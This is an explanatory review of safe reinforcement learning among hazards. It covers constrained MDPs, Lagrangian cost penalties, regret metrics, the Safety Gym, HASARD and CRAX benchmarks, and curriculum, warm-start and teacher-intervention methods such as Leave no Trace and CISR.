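# Curriculum and initialisation methods for safe reinforcement learning among hazards

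## What goes wrong when an agent learns by trial and error among hazards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and gradually favouring those that earned a high score. Engineers apply it to robots, vehicles and industrial control, where a bad action can break something or hurt someone. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on the damage the agent may do, but an agent with no knowledge of its surroundings normally finds out that something is dangerous by running into it. Curriculum and initialisation methods try to reduce this problem. A curriculum arranges training so that the agent meets the dangers gradually or under protection, and an initialisation method gives the agent some knowledge before it meets them.

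### A robot on a floor with hazards

As an example, a wheeled robot has to cross a floor to reach a goal. Some patches of the floor are hazards, where driving does harm, such as loose gravel that drains the battery or a strip where people walk. The *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the robot's speed and its distance from the goal and from each hazard. In each state the robot picks an *action* (turn, accelerate or brake) and receives a *reward*, a number that here is higher when the robot gets closer to the goal. The *policy* is the rule that picks the action, and is now usually a neural network. An *episode* is one run, from the starting point until the robot reaches the goal or time runs out.

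In each round of training, the robot drives a few episodes with its current policy, and the learning algorithm then adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more probable. For this to work, the robot must also try actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict, which is called *exploration*. The first episodes are almost all exploration, because the network's weights start out random and so the driving is close to random too. The robot has no experience to tell gravel from bare concrete until it has driven over both.

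Toonen and Simão (2025), in *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, simulated almost exactly this task, with a goal, several hazards and a varying starting position. Driving over a hazard adds cost. They set the cost limit at 5 per episode, low enough that the agent cannot pass through the centre of a hazard without exceeding it.

### Reward and cost kept apart

A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for every hazard contact, but would have to choose its size. If the penalty is too small, the robot crosses the gravel because the short cut still earns more reward; if it is too large, the robot may never leave its starting point. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, describe tuning the penalty by hand as difficult, because small changes in it determine whether the policy respects the limit.

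Most of the field therefore describes the task as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and the reward. A CMDP adds a second signal, the cost, and a cost budget *d* (papers also write "cost limit" or "safety threshold"). If R(π) is the expected total reward of an episode under policy π, and C(π) the expected total cost, the problem is:

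maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

Many papers shrink later rewards and costs by a discount factor slightly below one; the examples here use plain episode totals.

The budget limits only the expected cost, so a policy whose episodes have a cost of 0 half the time and 10 the other half meets a budget of 5 exactly. Such a gamble can even be the best solution. Suppose the robot can take a detour with reward 5 and cost 0, or a short cut with reward 10 and cost 10. Under a budget of 5, it does best by choosing each with equal probability, for an average reward of 7.5. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, stress that in CMDPs generally, the best compliant policy may have to be random.

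The short cut is also an example of what Xu and colleagues call a tempting policy, one that exceeds the budget and earns more reward than the best policy that stays within it. Such policies are the reason the constraint is needed, since maximising reward alone would otherwise solve the problem. They also mean that any improvement in reward can bring the agent closer to the hazards.

### The Lagrangian method and its early burst of cost

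The commonest way to solve a CMDP turns the budget into a price. The Lagrangian method folds reward and cost into one objective:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on cost relative to reward. Two updates alternate. The learning algorithm changes the policy so as to raise L at the current λ, and λ itself moves according to

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η (C(πₖ) − d))

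where k counts the rounds of training and η is a small step size. When the last round came in over budget, λ rises and cost weighs more in the next policy update. When it came in under budget, λ falls, though never below zero. Any standard algorithm can do the policy step, which makes the method easy to build. PPO-Lagrangian, which recurs throughout this literature, pairs it with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small.

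The method's weakness is that the penalty rises only after the agent has incurred costs. Suppose the budget is 5, the step size is 0.1, the multiplier starts at 0, and the average costs in five successive rounds are 25, 15, 8, 4 and 3. The multiplier after each round is then 2.0, 3.0, 3.3, 3.2 and 3.0. The cost of 25 comes from a policy trained without a penalty. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is over budget, and peaks only when most of the damage is over. Real training runs for hundreds or thousands of rounds, but events happen in the same order.

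*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the lag with control theory. The multiplier adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller lags a quarter of a cycle behind what it controls. The cost therefore overshoots its limit, the multiplier grows too large, and the policy becomes too cautious. The multiplier then shrinks, and the cost climbs again. The paper reports oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the tasks tried in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robots among hazards. Proofs that the method converges have also relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, so many policies can exceed the limit before the penalty is large enough to correct them.

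*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the usual reason for not starting with a large multiplier. The agent learns too slowly if the multiplier is too large at the start, although it violates the constraint as it learns if the multiplier is too small. When Stooke and colleagues raised the step size to make the multiplier change faster, the oscillations shrank and finally vanished, but the reward also fell because the multiplier swung between extremes and disturbed the learning.

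An agent's final scores don't show how often it exceeded its cost budget during training. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, logged PPO-Lagrangian on two simulated walking robots with a speed constraint and a cost budget of 25. The cost was over budget in 38.7% of the logged updates for Ant and 41.7% for Walker2d, yet the final mean costs they report for the same algorithm are 22.46 and 13.49, both within budget.

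Better rules for updating the multiplier help. Stooke and colleagues added one term that responds to the current violation and another that responds to the trend in cost, and both damped the swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The plain and trend-sensitive updates are special cases of this method. Yu and colleagues recompute the multiplier from each new batch of episodes and can raise it before the average cost reaches the budget. Their method cut the share of over-budget updates to 6.7% and 13.0% on the two robots.

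That is a large improvement, but no update rule for λ can prevent every cost, because it can act only on costs that the robot has already incurred. Stooke and colleagues' trend term removed the overshoot entirely in one task with a four-legged robot, where the cost approached the limit from below and the algorithm had a trend to act on. When a robot's random driving lands it on the gravel in the first episode, the algorithm has no earlier trend to act on.

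### Safe when?

Whether an early burst matters depends on what the system's user requires, and papers use "safe" for at least three different requirements.

The mildest requirement is that the agent be *safe after training*. Only the final policy has to satisfy C(π) ≤ d, and the agent may violate the constraint many times while learning it. Xu and colleagues call this safe deployment and treat it as the default meaning of safety in their survey. It is reasonable when all training happens in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. It is also the goal of the Lagrangian method. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against confusing the method with a hard safety filter and notes that physical systems often need further safeguards.

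A stricter requirement is that the agent stay *within budget on average during training*, which means that every policy it uses, from the first to the last, must have an expected cost of at most d. Stooke and colleagues describe this as the ideal problem to solve when a robot learns in the real world, but acknowledge that in practice some violations are often acceptable in exchange for reward.

The strictest constraint requires the cost to stay under its threshold with probability 1 at every step of every episode. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe seven forms of constraint between a limit on the expected total cost of an episode and this extreme. They name planetary exploration and medical treatment as fields that require the strictest constraint.

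An agent can keep its average cost within budget and still violate the constraint badly in rare episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) reports costs during training on a simulated task in which a car must reach a goal. A Lagrangian method had a mean cost of 16.65 per episode, but one episode in ten cost 51 or more. Constrained policy optimisation, which tries to keep each policy update within the constraint, did no better, with a mean of 16.75 and one episode in ten costing 53 or more. A variant of the Lagrangian method that targets the worst episodes reduced the mean to 1.02, but one episode in a hundred still cost 39 or more.

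Methods that meet the strictest demand, that the agent never act unsafely even while learning, rely on added assumptions or limit exploration. *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021) describes an agent that took no unsafe action in a Safety Gym experiment, while three standard algorithms made mistakes as they learned. The method divided the floor into a grid of 50 by 50 cells and assumed that sensor readings predict danger in a fairly simple way. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds methods of this kind more conservative in general, since they can explore only a smaller part of the state space. An agent that must never touch a hazard also cannot learn what a hazard is by touching one, and Xu and colleagues regard a guarantee during training as hard to give at all unless the designer knows something about the system beforehand.

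### Constraint violation regret

Most of the experiments on curricula need a number for the harm an agent does on the way to its final policy, and the usual choice is constraint violation regret. Efroni and colleagues defined it for CMDPs as the sum, over all K training episodes, of the expected cost above the budget:

Regret(K) = Σₖ max(0, C(πₖ) − d)

Because of the "max", an episode under budget contributes zero, so a cautious episode cannot offset a reckless one. Without it, violations can cancel out, as Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) show in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* with an agent that alternates between unsafe and overly safe policies. With a budget of 5 and costs of 10, 0, 10 and 0, the signed differences sum to zero, although the agent exceeded the budget in every second episode. With the "max", the regret is 10.

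Efroni and colleagues could bound only the signed sum for Lagrangian-type algorithms. In 2024, Müller and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm of this type whose true regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Their result covers tasks with a finite number of states and actions, which excludes most robots.

Now compare two robots over five episodes with a budget of 5.

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Regret |
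|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A: expected cost | 25 | 15 | 8 | 4 | 3 | |
| Robot A: excess over budget | 20 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Robot B: expected cost | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | |
| Robot B: excess over budget | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Robot A has more than six times the regret of Robot B, but it ends up with a compliant policy, while Robot B never complies. Regret is therefore no evidence of whether an agent has learned to be safe. It measures what happened during training, and the final policy has to be measured separately.

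The ranking also depends on when counting stops. If both robots continue as they ended, Robot A's total stays at 33 while Robot B's rises by 1 per episode, so Robot B's total passes Robot A's in episode 34. In a published plot of regret against time, the slope at the end is therefore as informative as the height, because it shows whether the agent now complies (flat) or not (rising).

The size and frequency of violations can also rank robots differently. Robot A broke the budget in three episodes out of five and Robot B in all five, so counting violations reverses their order. Regret also treats one episode at 25 as being as bad as twenty episodes at 6. That may be fair for battery drain, but it is hard to defend for collisions with people. A designer who cares about the single worst episode should also look at the tail of the distribution.

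Regret is defined using the policy's expected cost, but an experimenter sees only the costs of individual episodes. The coin-tossing robot, whose episodes cost 0 or 10 with equal probability, has an expected cost of 5 and a true regret of zero. Applying the formula to each episode separately would give an average regret of 2.5 per episode. Averaging costs over a batch of episodes before taking the excess reduces this error. Regret figures from papers that average differently are not directly comparable.

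### What a curriculum or an initialisation changes

Both kinds of remedy can be used with the Lagrangian method. They act on the first episodes, when most of Robot A's regret arises, before the policy has learned to avoid hazards and before any constraint violations have raised the multiplier.

A curriculum is an ordered sequence of training tasks, safeguards or limits that leads to the target task, the one the agent must finally perform. The robot might practise first on an empty floor, then with one patch of gravel off to the side, then with gravel straight ahead, and finally on the full course. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a learning driver that starts in a traffic scene without cars or pedestrians. The agent still explores clumsily at first, but there is little to hit, and it can already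 steer by the time the hazards appear. Toonen and Simão found that PPO-Lagrangian agents on a curriculum that advanced with their progress had lower regret than agents that started on the target task, and attributed this to a smaller cost spike at the beginning.

Training on an empty floor improves the robot's driving but does not teach it to avoid hazards. Its cost there is zero, below the budget of 5, so the update rule keeps the multiplier at zero, and the robot meets its first hazard with no penalty on cost. It has to learn to avoid hazards in the intermediate tasks.

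The regret figure also needs careful interpretation when an agent trains on a curriculum. Koprulu and colleagues compute it on whichever tasks the agent faces in each episode, which is right for measuring actual harm. But an agent that stayed on the empty floor forever would score zero and be of no use on the target task.

An initialisation changes what the agent knows when it begins, without changing the task. This knowledge may be a policy, an estimate of which situations are dangerous, or a model of how the environment behaves. The most direct version is a warm start, in which online training begins from a policy or value estimates (predictions of future reward or cost) trained earlier, for instance on recorded drives. The robot then starts with some competence instead of driving randomly, provided the multiplier also starts at a value that suits the inherited policy.

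In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied tasks with finitely many states in which a strictly safe policy exists, meaning one whose expected cost is below the budget. If the agent knows such a policy and its cost in advance, their algorithm keeps the expected cost of every training episode within budget, with a probability that the designer can set as close to 1 as desired. If the agent knows only that such a policy exists and what it costs, the algorithm guarantees only a fixed limit on total violation, and episodes under budget offset those over it. Knowing one safe policy in advance therefore lets the agent meet the demand "within budget on average during training" rather than only "safe after training".

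A curriculum needs a designer who can build or select easier versions of the task that are harmless enough to fail in and similar enough to the target task for the skills to carry over. An initialisation needs a trustworthy source of earlier knowledge, such as recorded data, a simulator or an existing cautious controller. That knowledge must come from conditions close to those the agent will face.

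## How is safety measured in test environments with fixed and moving hazards?

Researchers test most curricula and initialisation methods in simulators, where they can count collisions without causing real damage. Their results depend on how the simulated hazards behave, what counts as harm and which metric the researchers report. Common test environments are Safety Gym and its successor Safety-Gymnasium, in which robots drive or walk among obstacles, and HASARD, a set of tasks inside a video game. CRAX, a benchmark from 2026, adapts some of the robot tasks to graphics processors so that they run much faster.

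### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

OpenAI released the Safety Gym suite in November 2019 to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they are still training (*Safety Gym*, 2019). In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected training to move from simulators to the real world, because some things, such as how people interact with AI systems, are hard to simulate. Ji, Zhang and colleagues later rebuilt the suite on newer software and added robots, tasks and camera views (*Safety-Gymnasium*, 2023).

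The original suite has three robots. Point has one motor for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two separately driven wheels and a third that rolls freely, and Doggo walks on four legs. Safety-Gymnasium adds Racecar, which steers with its front wheels, and Ant, a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. Sensors on the robot measure its acceleration, speed, rotation and heading, and a simulated lidar measures how close the surrounding objects are. The lidar doesn't measure these objects' speeds, so an agent needs more than one reading to work out where a moving object is going. Ji and colleagues found that one version of the original lidar missed low-lying objects.

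In the Goal task, the robot drives to a marked spot, and a new spot then appears at random. In Button, it touches whichever of several buttons is lit. In Push, it moves a box to a marked spot. All three tasks give a small reward for progress and a larger one for success. Level 0 of a task has no obstacles, Level 1 adds some, and Level 2 adds more. When Ji and colleagues trained the Car robot on Goal with an algorithm that ignores cost, its final cost per episode was 59 at Level 1 and 216 at Level 2.

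The suite has four main types of obstacle:

- **Hazard zones** are areas of floor that the robot can drive through, at a cost.
- **Vases** are fragile objects in the Goal tasks. Touching or shifting one adds cost.
- **Pillars** are large fixed cylinders, and contact with one normally adds cost.
- **Gremlins** are moving objects, and only the Button tasks contain them.

Ji and colleagues describe gremlins as moving objects that can interact with the agent, but do not specify their path. In the suite's public code, each gremlin moves in a small circle regardless of what the robot does. Results from the Goal and Push tasks are therefore evidence only about fixed hazards.

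The two suites also count cost differently. By default, the original suite records a cost of 1 for any time step with a violation and 0 otherwise, so a light brush against a vase counts the same as a hard collision, and hitting two objects at once counts the same as hitting one. Ji and colleagues objected that this discards information, so they let costs vary in size and add up. Their experiments use a cost limit of 25 per episode, five times the limit that Toonen and Simão set.

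### HASARD

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents six tasks built on the engine of the video game Doom. The agent receives only a first-person image with a 90-degree field of view, so it cannot see hazards behind it. An episode lasts 2,100 steps, or one minute of game time.

| Task | Aim | What adds cost | What moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Carry weapons to the starting zone | Carrying too much weight; at Level 3, falling into acid | No hazards |
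| Remedy Rush | Collect health items | Picking up harmful items | No hazards, though new items keep appearing |
| Collateral Damage | Shoot distant enemies from a fixed spot | Killing neutral characters | Neutral characters, slowly and at random |
| Volcanic Venture | Collect items while jumping between platforms | Standing on lava | Platforms, from Level 2 |
| Precipice Plunge | Climb down into a cave | Damage from falls | Pillars underfoot, at Level 3 |
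| Detonator's Dilemma | Shoot explosive barrels | Killing neutral characters or getting hurt | Neutral characters, between patrol points |

The neutral bystanders most resemble pedestrians in a real robot's path. In Detonator's Dilemma, the game sends each bystander towards one of seven patrol points and picks a new point at random every five seconds. Bystanders move twice as fast at Level 3 as at Level 1. In Collateral Damage, rockets take time to arrive, so the agent must predict where the bystanders will be when a rocket explodes. The number of bystanders rises from four to six over the three levels, and they become easier to kill.

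Higher levels can also introduce new rules. In Remedy Rush, the lights go out periodically from Level 2 onward, and in Armament Burden, Level 3 adds worthless objects that weigh the agent down. An agent that moves up a level may therefore need a new skill as well as more precision.

In the HASARD paper, Tomilin and colleagues criticise Safety-Gymnasium because its hazards either stand still or follow predetermined paths. The documentation largely supports this. Hazard zones and pillars are fixed, vases move only when something hits them, and gremlins move in a predetermined circle. The Button tasks do have moving hazards, so the suite as a whole isn't static. Tomilin and colleagues also list Safety-Gymnasium as lacking randomness, while Ji and colleagues describe its navigation tasks as highly random. They may mean different kinds of randomness, since Safety-Gymnasium redraws goal positions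 at random but does not vary the gremlins' movement in the same way.

HASARD's own bystanders are more predictable than the criticism might suggest. Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that the patrol points make movement easier to predict. Neither the patrol rule nor the slow random movement depends on what the agent does. A real pedestrian may step aside or freeze when a robot approaches, and neither gremlins nor HASARD's bystanders test how an agent handles such reactions.

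### CRAX

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) has eight tasks with three levels each. Three are navigation tasks called Goal, Push and Circle. In Circle, the robot orbits a point without leaving a boundary. In four others, a robot has to move forward while keeping to a speed limit, staying under a low ceiling, stepping around marked zones or holding certain feet off the ground. In the last, a robot arm reaches for a target among flat hazards. The agent normally receives measurements of its own body, plus lidar and compass readings in the navigation tasks, but it can learn from camera images instead.

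None of the eight tasks has a moving hazard. At Levels 2 and 3 of Push, the goal moves at a constant speed, so the agent must anticipate its movement, but the objects the agent must avoid are fixed. Better performance on CRAX Push is therefore not evidence that an agent can avoid moving hazards.

CRAX grades some costs by severity. For a round hazard zone in Goal, the cost at each step is proportional to

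max(0, 1 − distance from the centre / radius)

This measure is zero at the hazard's edge and highest at its centre. Driving halfway in for two steps adds as much to the total as sitting at the centre for one.

The levels provide a ready-made curriculum, but a higher level is not always harder for a given algorithm. In the Goal task, Level 1 has 12 hazard zones and no solid obstacles, while Level 2 has 8 of each. FOCOPS, an algorithm that restricts how far each update can change the policy, earned a reward of 37.2 at Level 1 and 73.3 at Level 2, with costs close to the limit of 25 at both.

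### Final cost

Studies usually compare algorithms by final cost, the average cost over a set of test episodes run after training has ended. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare algorithms on the reward and cost of the final policy. Final cost measures how safe the agent is after training, although OpenAI built Safety Gym to study safety during training.

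CRAX's speed-limit task for a humanoid robot is another case in which final costs within budget don't reveal earlier violations. At Level 1, the final costs were 12.0 for PPO-Lagrangian, 14.3 for its trend-sensitive variant and 19.3 for P3O, an algorithm that raises the penalty on cost when the policy exceeds the budget. All three costs are below the budget of 25, but each algorithm exceeded it during training, and P3O's overshoot averaged more than 25 over the whole run. FOCOPS stayed within budget throughout but barely learned to run.

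A low final cost can also come from an agent that does almost nothing. On Level 2 of Goal with the Doggo robot, Ji and colleagues tested eight algorithms that take cost into account. Seven had a final cost of zero and the eighth had a cost of 3.33, but their highest reward was 0.28, compared with 42.04 for the algorithm that ignored cost. In a version of HASARD with a cost budget of zero, the constrained agents mostly learned to stand still.

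Averages can also make serious harm look acceptable. In HASARD's Collateral Damage environment, each dead bystander adds one unit of cost. At Level 3, the agent with the highest reward within the budget killed an average of 4.97 bystanders and shot 14.51 enemies per one-minute episode, which counts as safe because the budget allows that many deaths. If the bystanders stood for real people, a designer would need a different constraint as well as a better algorithm.

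### Success within budget

Many comparisons combine cost with performance. For example, a researcher can count the episodes in which the agent both completes the task and stays within its cost budget, which excludes agents that keep cost low by standing still. This criterion is stricter than the budget in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which limits only the average cost across episodes.

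CRAX applies a similar test to whole training runs. It counts a policy as safe if its average cost is below 25, and gives a "win" to the safe policy with the highest reward. PPO-Lagrangian was safe most often, in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and level, but won only two. P3O had the most wins, with eight, although it was safe in 71% of the combinations.

A sharp cost threshold exaggerates small differences. On Level 1 of CRAX's Goal task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. PPO-Lagrangian won because FOCOPS exceeded the cost budget, although the uncertainty in results on this task is typically around 5% even with ten training runs. Under the same threshold, a cost of 24.9 counts as no less safe than the 10.2 another algorithm achieved on the task. A budget can also be too loose to test safety. At Level 1 of two other CRAX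 tasks, even the algorithm that ignores cost finished within budget.

### Failures during training

A count of failures during training is easier to relate to physical damage, but a failure may be a time step in a forbidden state, a separate collision or an episode that ends in a crash. If a robot gets stuck on forbidden gravel for 30 steps, that counts as 30 failures under the first definition and one under each of the others. If the simulator ends the episode at the first contact, all three definitions give a count of one.

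Violation rates per time step are also hard to judge without converting them. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022) trained one policy to propose actions and another to correct dangerous ones, and reported rates as low as one violation per 2,000 time steps on crowded Safety Gym tasks. With a cost of 1 per violation, a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps would allow one every 40 steps, so their rate is 50 times lower. But HASARD's and CRAX's main experiments train for 500 million steps. At one violation per 2,000 steps, such a run would contain 250,000 violations, which may be tolerable in a simulator but not on a physical robot.

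Raw counts also make agents that train for less time look safer, and they don't measure severity. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* describes an alternative, the average cost over all of training. This average reflects severity if the underlying cost does, but very cautious episodes can offset reckless ones. Constraint violation regret prevents this offsetting. CRAX includes a variant of regret that divides the cost above the budget by the length of training and by the budget. A value of 0.5 means that the average excess was half the budget, so tasks with different budgets can be compared.

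### Worst cost during training

The highest cost recorded during training shows the size of the early burst in cost, which a curriculum or warm start should reduce, but not how long the burst lasted. An agent that reaches a cost of 100 once and then stays within the limit scores worse on this measure than one that stays at 60 throughout, although the second accumulates far more cost.

The reported worst cost also depends on how researchers average costs in their logs. CRAX logs the cost every million steps. An episode of its Goal task lasts 1,000 steps, so one logged value can average about 1,000 episodes. If one of those episodes had a cost of 500 and the rest had none, the logged value would be 0.5. The worst cost in a published training curve is therefore usually the highest average, which can be far below the cost of the worst episode. Shorter averaging periods would show higher peaks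 for the same agent.

Each measure misses something, so it makes sense to report training and testing separately. *Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes this, with a set of measures for each phase.

### Harm before the count begins

Whether a warm start appears to make training safer can depend on when measurement begins. Suppose engineers let a robot drive at random to collect data, and it crashes 100 times. They train a policy on the data, and the robot crashes 5 more times while learning the real task. A robot that learns the task from scratch crashes 60 times. The warm start has fewer crashes if only those on the real task count (5 against 60), but more if those during data collection count too (105 against 60).

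The total should include the first 100 crashes if the engineers caused them to train this robot. Leaving them out is reasonable if they happened in a simulator or if the recordings already existed for another reason. If one data set serves many later tasks, each task's total should include only part of the harm.

The safety-editor paper by Yu and colleagues separates methods that start with information about safety from methods that must learn it by exploring. The first group includes methods that are given the unsafe states in advance and methods that first train on offline data. These methods can have few or no violations once they start exploring, but that does not show that they learn more safely than a method without such help.

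In CRAX's transfer experiment, Tomilin and colleagues first trained a policy on the hardest level without any constraint, then used it to initialise a safe algorithm for the remaining half of the training steps. The total number of steps was the same as in direct training, but they compared only the final reward and cost, which left out violations during the unconstrained half. After a full run on Level 3 of Goal, the unconstrained algorithm had a cost of 193 per episode, nearly eight times the budget.

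### What a fair test must hold equal

A fair test of a curriculum or warm start compares it with direct training on the target task and holds the following equal:

- **The final test.** Both agents face the same target task, with the same number, speed and movement of hazards. Scores on a curriculum's easier tasks don't count towards it.
- **Total experience.** The number of steps includes the earlier tasks and any data used in pre-training. HASARD's curriculum test, for example, compared 100 million steps on each of three levels with 300 million on the hardest.
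- **The count of harm.** Both totals use the same definition of cost and the same budget, and include any violations that the researchers caused in preparation. A separate figure for the target task is useful too.
- **Prior knowledge.** If one agent receives recorded data, a list of dangerous states or a backup policy, the other should have access to it as well, so that the test isolates how the method uses it.
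- **The starting multiplier.** Its value alone affects both safety and learning, so a warm start that also raises the multiplier changes two things at once.
- **Tuning.** Both methods need the same effort. In CRAX's Push task, a tighter limit on policy changes raised the reward of three algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS.
- **Repeated runs.** Both methods need the same number of runs from different random starts, and at least five. In CRAX, the margin of error averaged 90% of the mean result with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five.

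## Can a teacher keep the agent safe by stepping in during training?

An agent can face all the hazards from its first episode if a second controller takes over whenever it gets too close to one. On the floor with gravel, this controller could steer the robot back at the edge of each patch. The controller has to detect danger before the robot reaches it, and the robot eventually has to work without the controller.

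### A reset policy that aborts risky attempts

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained the second controller together with the agent. They wanted to reduce hard resets, in which a person has to put the robot or its surroundings back in order before learning can continue, for example after the robot pushes an object off its table. They considered an action safe if the robot could undo it.

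The method trains two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to bring everything back to the starting state, for which it earns its own reward. The reset policy has a critic, a learned estimate of future reward, written Q_reset(s, a) for action a in state s. Before each forward action, the algorithm checks that

Q_reset(s, a) ≥ Q_min

If an action's Q_reset value is too low, the algorithm discards the action and switches to the reset policy, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an early abort. When the reset reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, Q_reset estimates the probability that the reset policy will succeed. A threshold of 0.4 then blocks any action that leaves an estimated chance of return below 40%.

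In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without increasing the steps needed to solve the task. A simulated arm that could push a puck out of reach learned somewhat more slowly than a standard agent, but reached the same reward with half the hard resets. A simulated runner on a 14-metre cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets as the standard agent and earned more reward, perhaps because it spent less of its training stuck.

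The early aborts also produce a curriculum that nobody designed. At first the reset policy can return only from nearby states, so the aborts keep the agent close to its starting point. As the reset policy improves, the agent can go further before an abort. Eysenbach and colleagues used this to teach a robot arm to put a peg in a hole, but made insertion the reset policy's job instead of the forward policy's. Each episode began with the peg in the hole, the forward policy pulled it out, and the reset policy had to put it back. Early in training the aborts came when the peg had hardly moved, so putting it back was easy. Later they came when the peg was further out. An agent that practised only insertion, always starting with the peg outside the hole, never improved, because it earned a reward only once the peg was in.

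The weakness is that the reset policy also learns about danger by trial and error. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Training 20 critics instead of one reduced the critic's errors in unfamiliar states, but the early failures remain. The method also counts every hard reset as equally bad, whether the robot broke a glass or mislaid a block. *Leave no Trace* detects a failed return by comparing states inside a simulator, but an agent in the real world may not know that it has done something irreversible. *When to Ask for Help* describes an agent that learns to detect irreversible states while asking a person about them as rarely as possible.

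### Interventions and a limit on rescues

Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, started with safeguards that already work and looked for the best order in which to use them. In their method, CISR, the learning agent is the student and the program that selects safeguards is the teacher. They compare the teacher to a parent who may not be able to explain how to balance on a bicycle but can still help a child learn to ride, first with training wheels, then by running alongside, and then with knee and elbow guards.

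CISR models the task as a CMDP in which unsafe states, such as a crash, end the episode. Each episode can therefore contain at most one failure, so the expected cost is the probability of failing. Turchetta and colleagues write the limit on this probability as κ. If κ is 0.1, the final policy may fail in up to one episode in ten on average.

Each safeguard, or intervention, consists of a set of trigger states and a reset rule. When the student enters a trigger state, the reset rule moves it to a safe state outside the set. Each intervention *i* thus turns the original task into a modified CMDP:

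- Outside the trigger states, everything works as in the original task.
- In a trigger state, the student's action has no effect. The reset rule picks the next state, and the student earns no reward for that step.
- The expected number of failures per episode must be at most κᵢ, and the expected number of rescues at most τᵢ.

The limit on rescues, τᵢ, exists because the student will not have its teacher after training. Some safeguards are only available in a laboratory, such as a motion-capture system that tracks a robot and stops it before a collision. Without the limit, the best policy might use rescues as part of its route, for instance by driving straight at the gravel because the teacher always puts the robot down in a convenient spot. The student learns with a form of the Lagrangian method, so it may exceed the limit during training.

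### Two propositions about safety

Turchetta and colleagues prove one result about the policy that the student ends up with and another about the failures along the way.

**Eventual safety.** If τᵢ + κᵢ ≤ κ, every policy that respects both limits in the modified task also stays within the budget of the original task, with no teacher present.

To see why, take such a policy and remove the teacher. Any episode that now fails either passed through a trigger state or did not. Up to the first trigger state, the original and modified tasks are identical, so the student reaches one with the same probability as before. That probability cannot exceed the expected number of rescues, which is at most τᵢ. Episodes that fail without touching a trigger state also run identically in both tasks, and their probability is at most κᵢ. Therefore:

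P(failure without the teacher) ≤ τᵢ + κᵢ ≤ κ

With a budget of 0.1 and a teacher that never lets the student fail (κᵢ = 0), the final policy may need at most one rescue in ten episodes on average. The argument assumes that every rescue prevents a failure. This is pessimistic when the trigger states extend far from the danger, since many students would have turned away in time. The proposition does not establish whether the student will find such a policy before training ends.

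The student never fails during training if every unsafe state is a trigger state and no single action can lead from a non-trigger state to an unsafe one.

A small grid shows what this requires. The student starts at S and moves one cell up, down, left or right. L is a lake, and T marks the other trigger cells:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| · | · | · | · | · |
| · | · | T | · | · |
| · | T | L | T | · |
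| · | · | T | · | · |
| S | · | · | · | · |

The student can reach the lake only from one of the four T cells. When it enters one, the reset rule replaces its next move, so it cannot step into the water. The corner cells diagonal to the lake don't need to be triggers because the student cannot move diagonally. The trigger set also includes the lake itself, so that a reset, which always places the student outside the set, cannot put it in the water.

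The guarantee holds for any student, even one that moves at random, but only if the triggers leave no gaps. If the designer forgets the T on the left, a student that enters that cell may step into the lake. The designer must also know how far the student can travel in one step. If the ice sometimes carried it two cells in a straight line, the cell beyond each T would have to be a trigger too, and if the lake moved, the triggers would have to move with it.

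### A teacher that learns from one student after another

If every intervention satisfies the second proposition, any sequence of them is safe, so the teacher can choose the sequence that teaches best. CISR trains the teacher over many rounds. In each round, a new student trains from start to finish, and the teacher then adjusts its rule based on the student's final performance.

The rule consists of an ordered list of interventions and two thresholds for each switch. The teacher moves to the next intervention when the student's average reward is above one threshold and its excess of rescues over the limit is below the other. The student keeps its policy and value estimates when the intervention changes. A rule with one switch has four adjustable numbers (two interventions and two thresholds), and a rule with two switches has seven.

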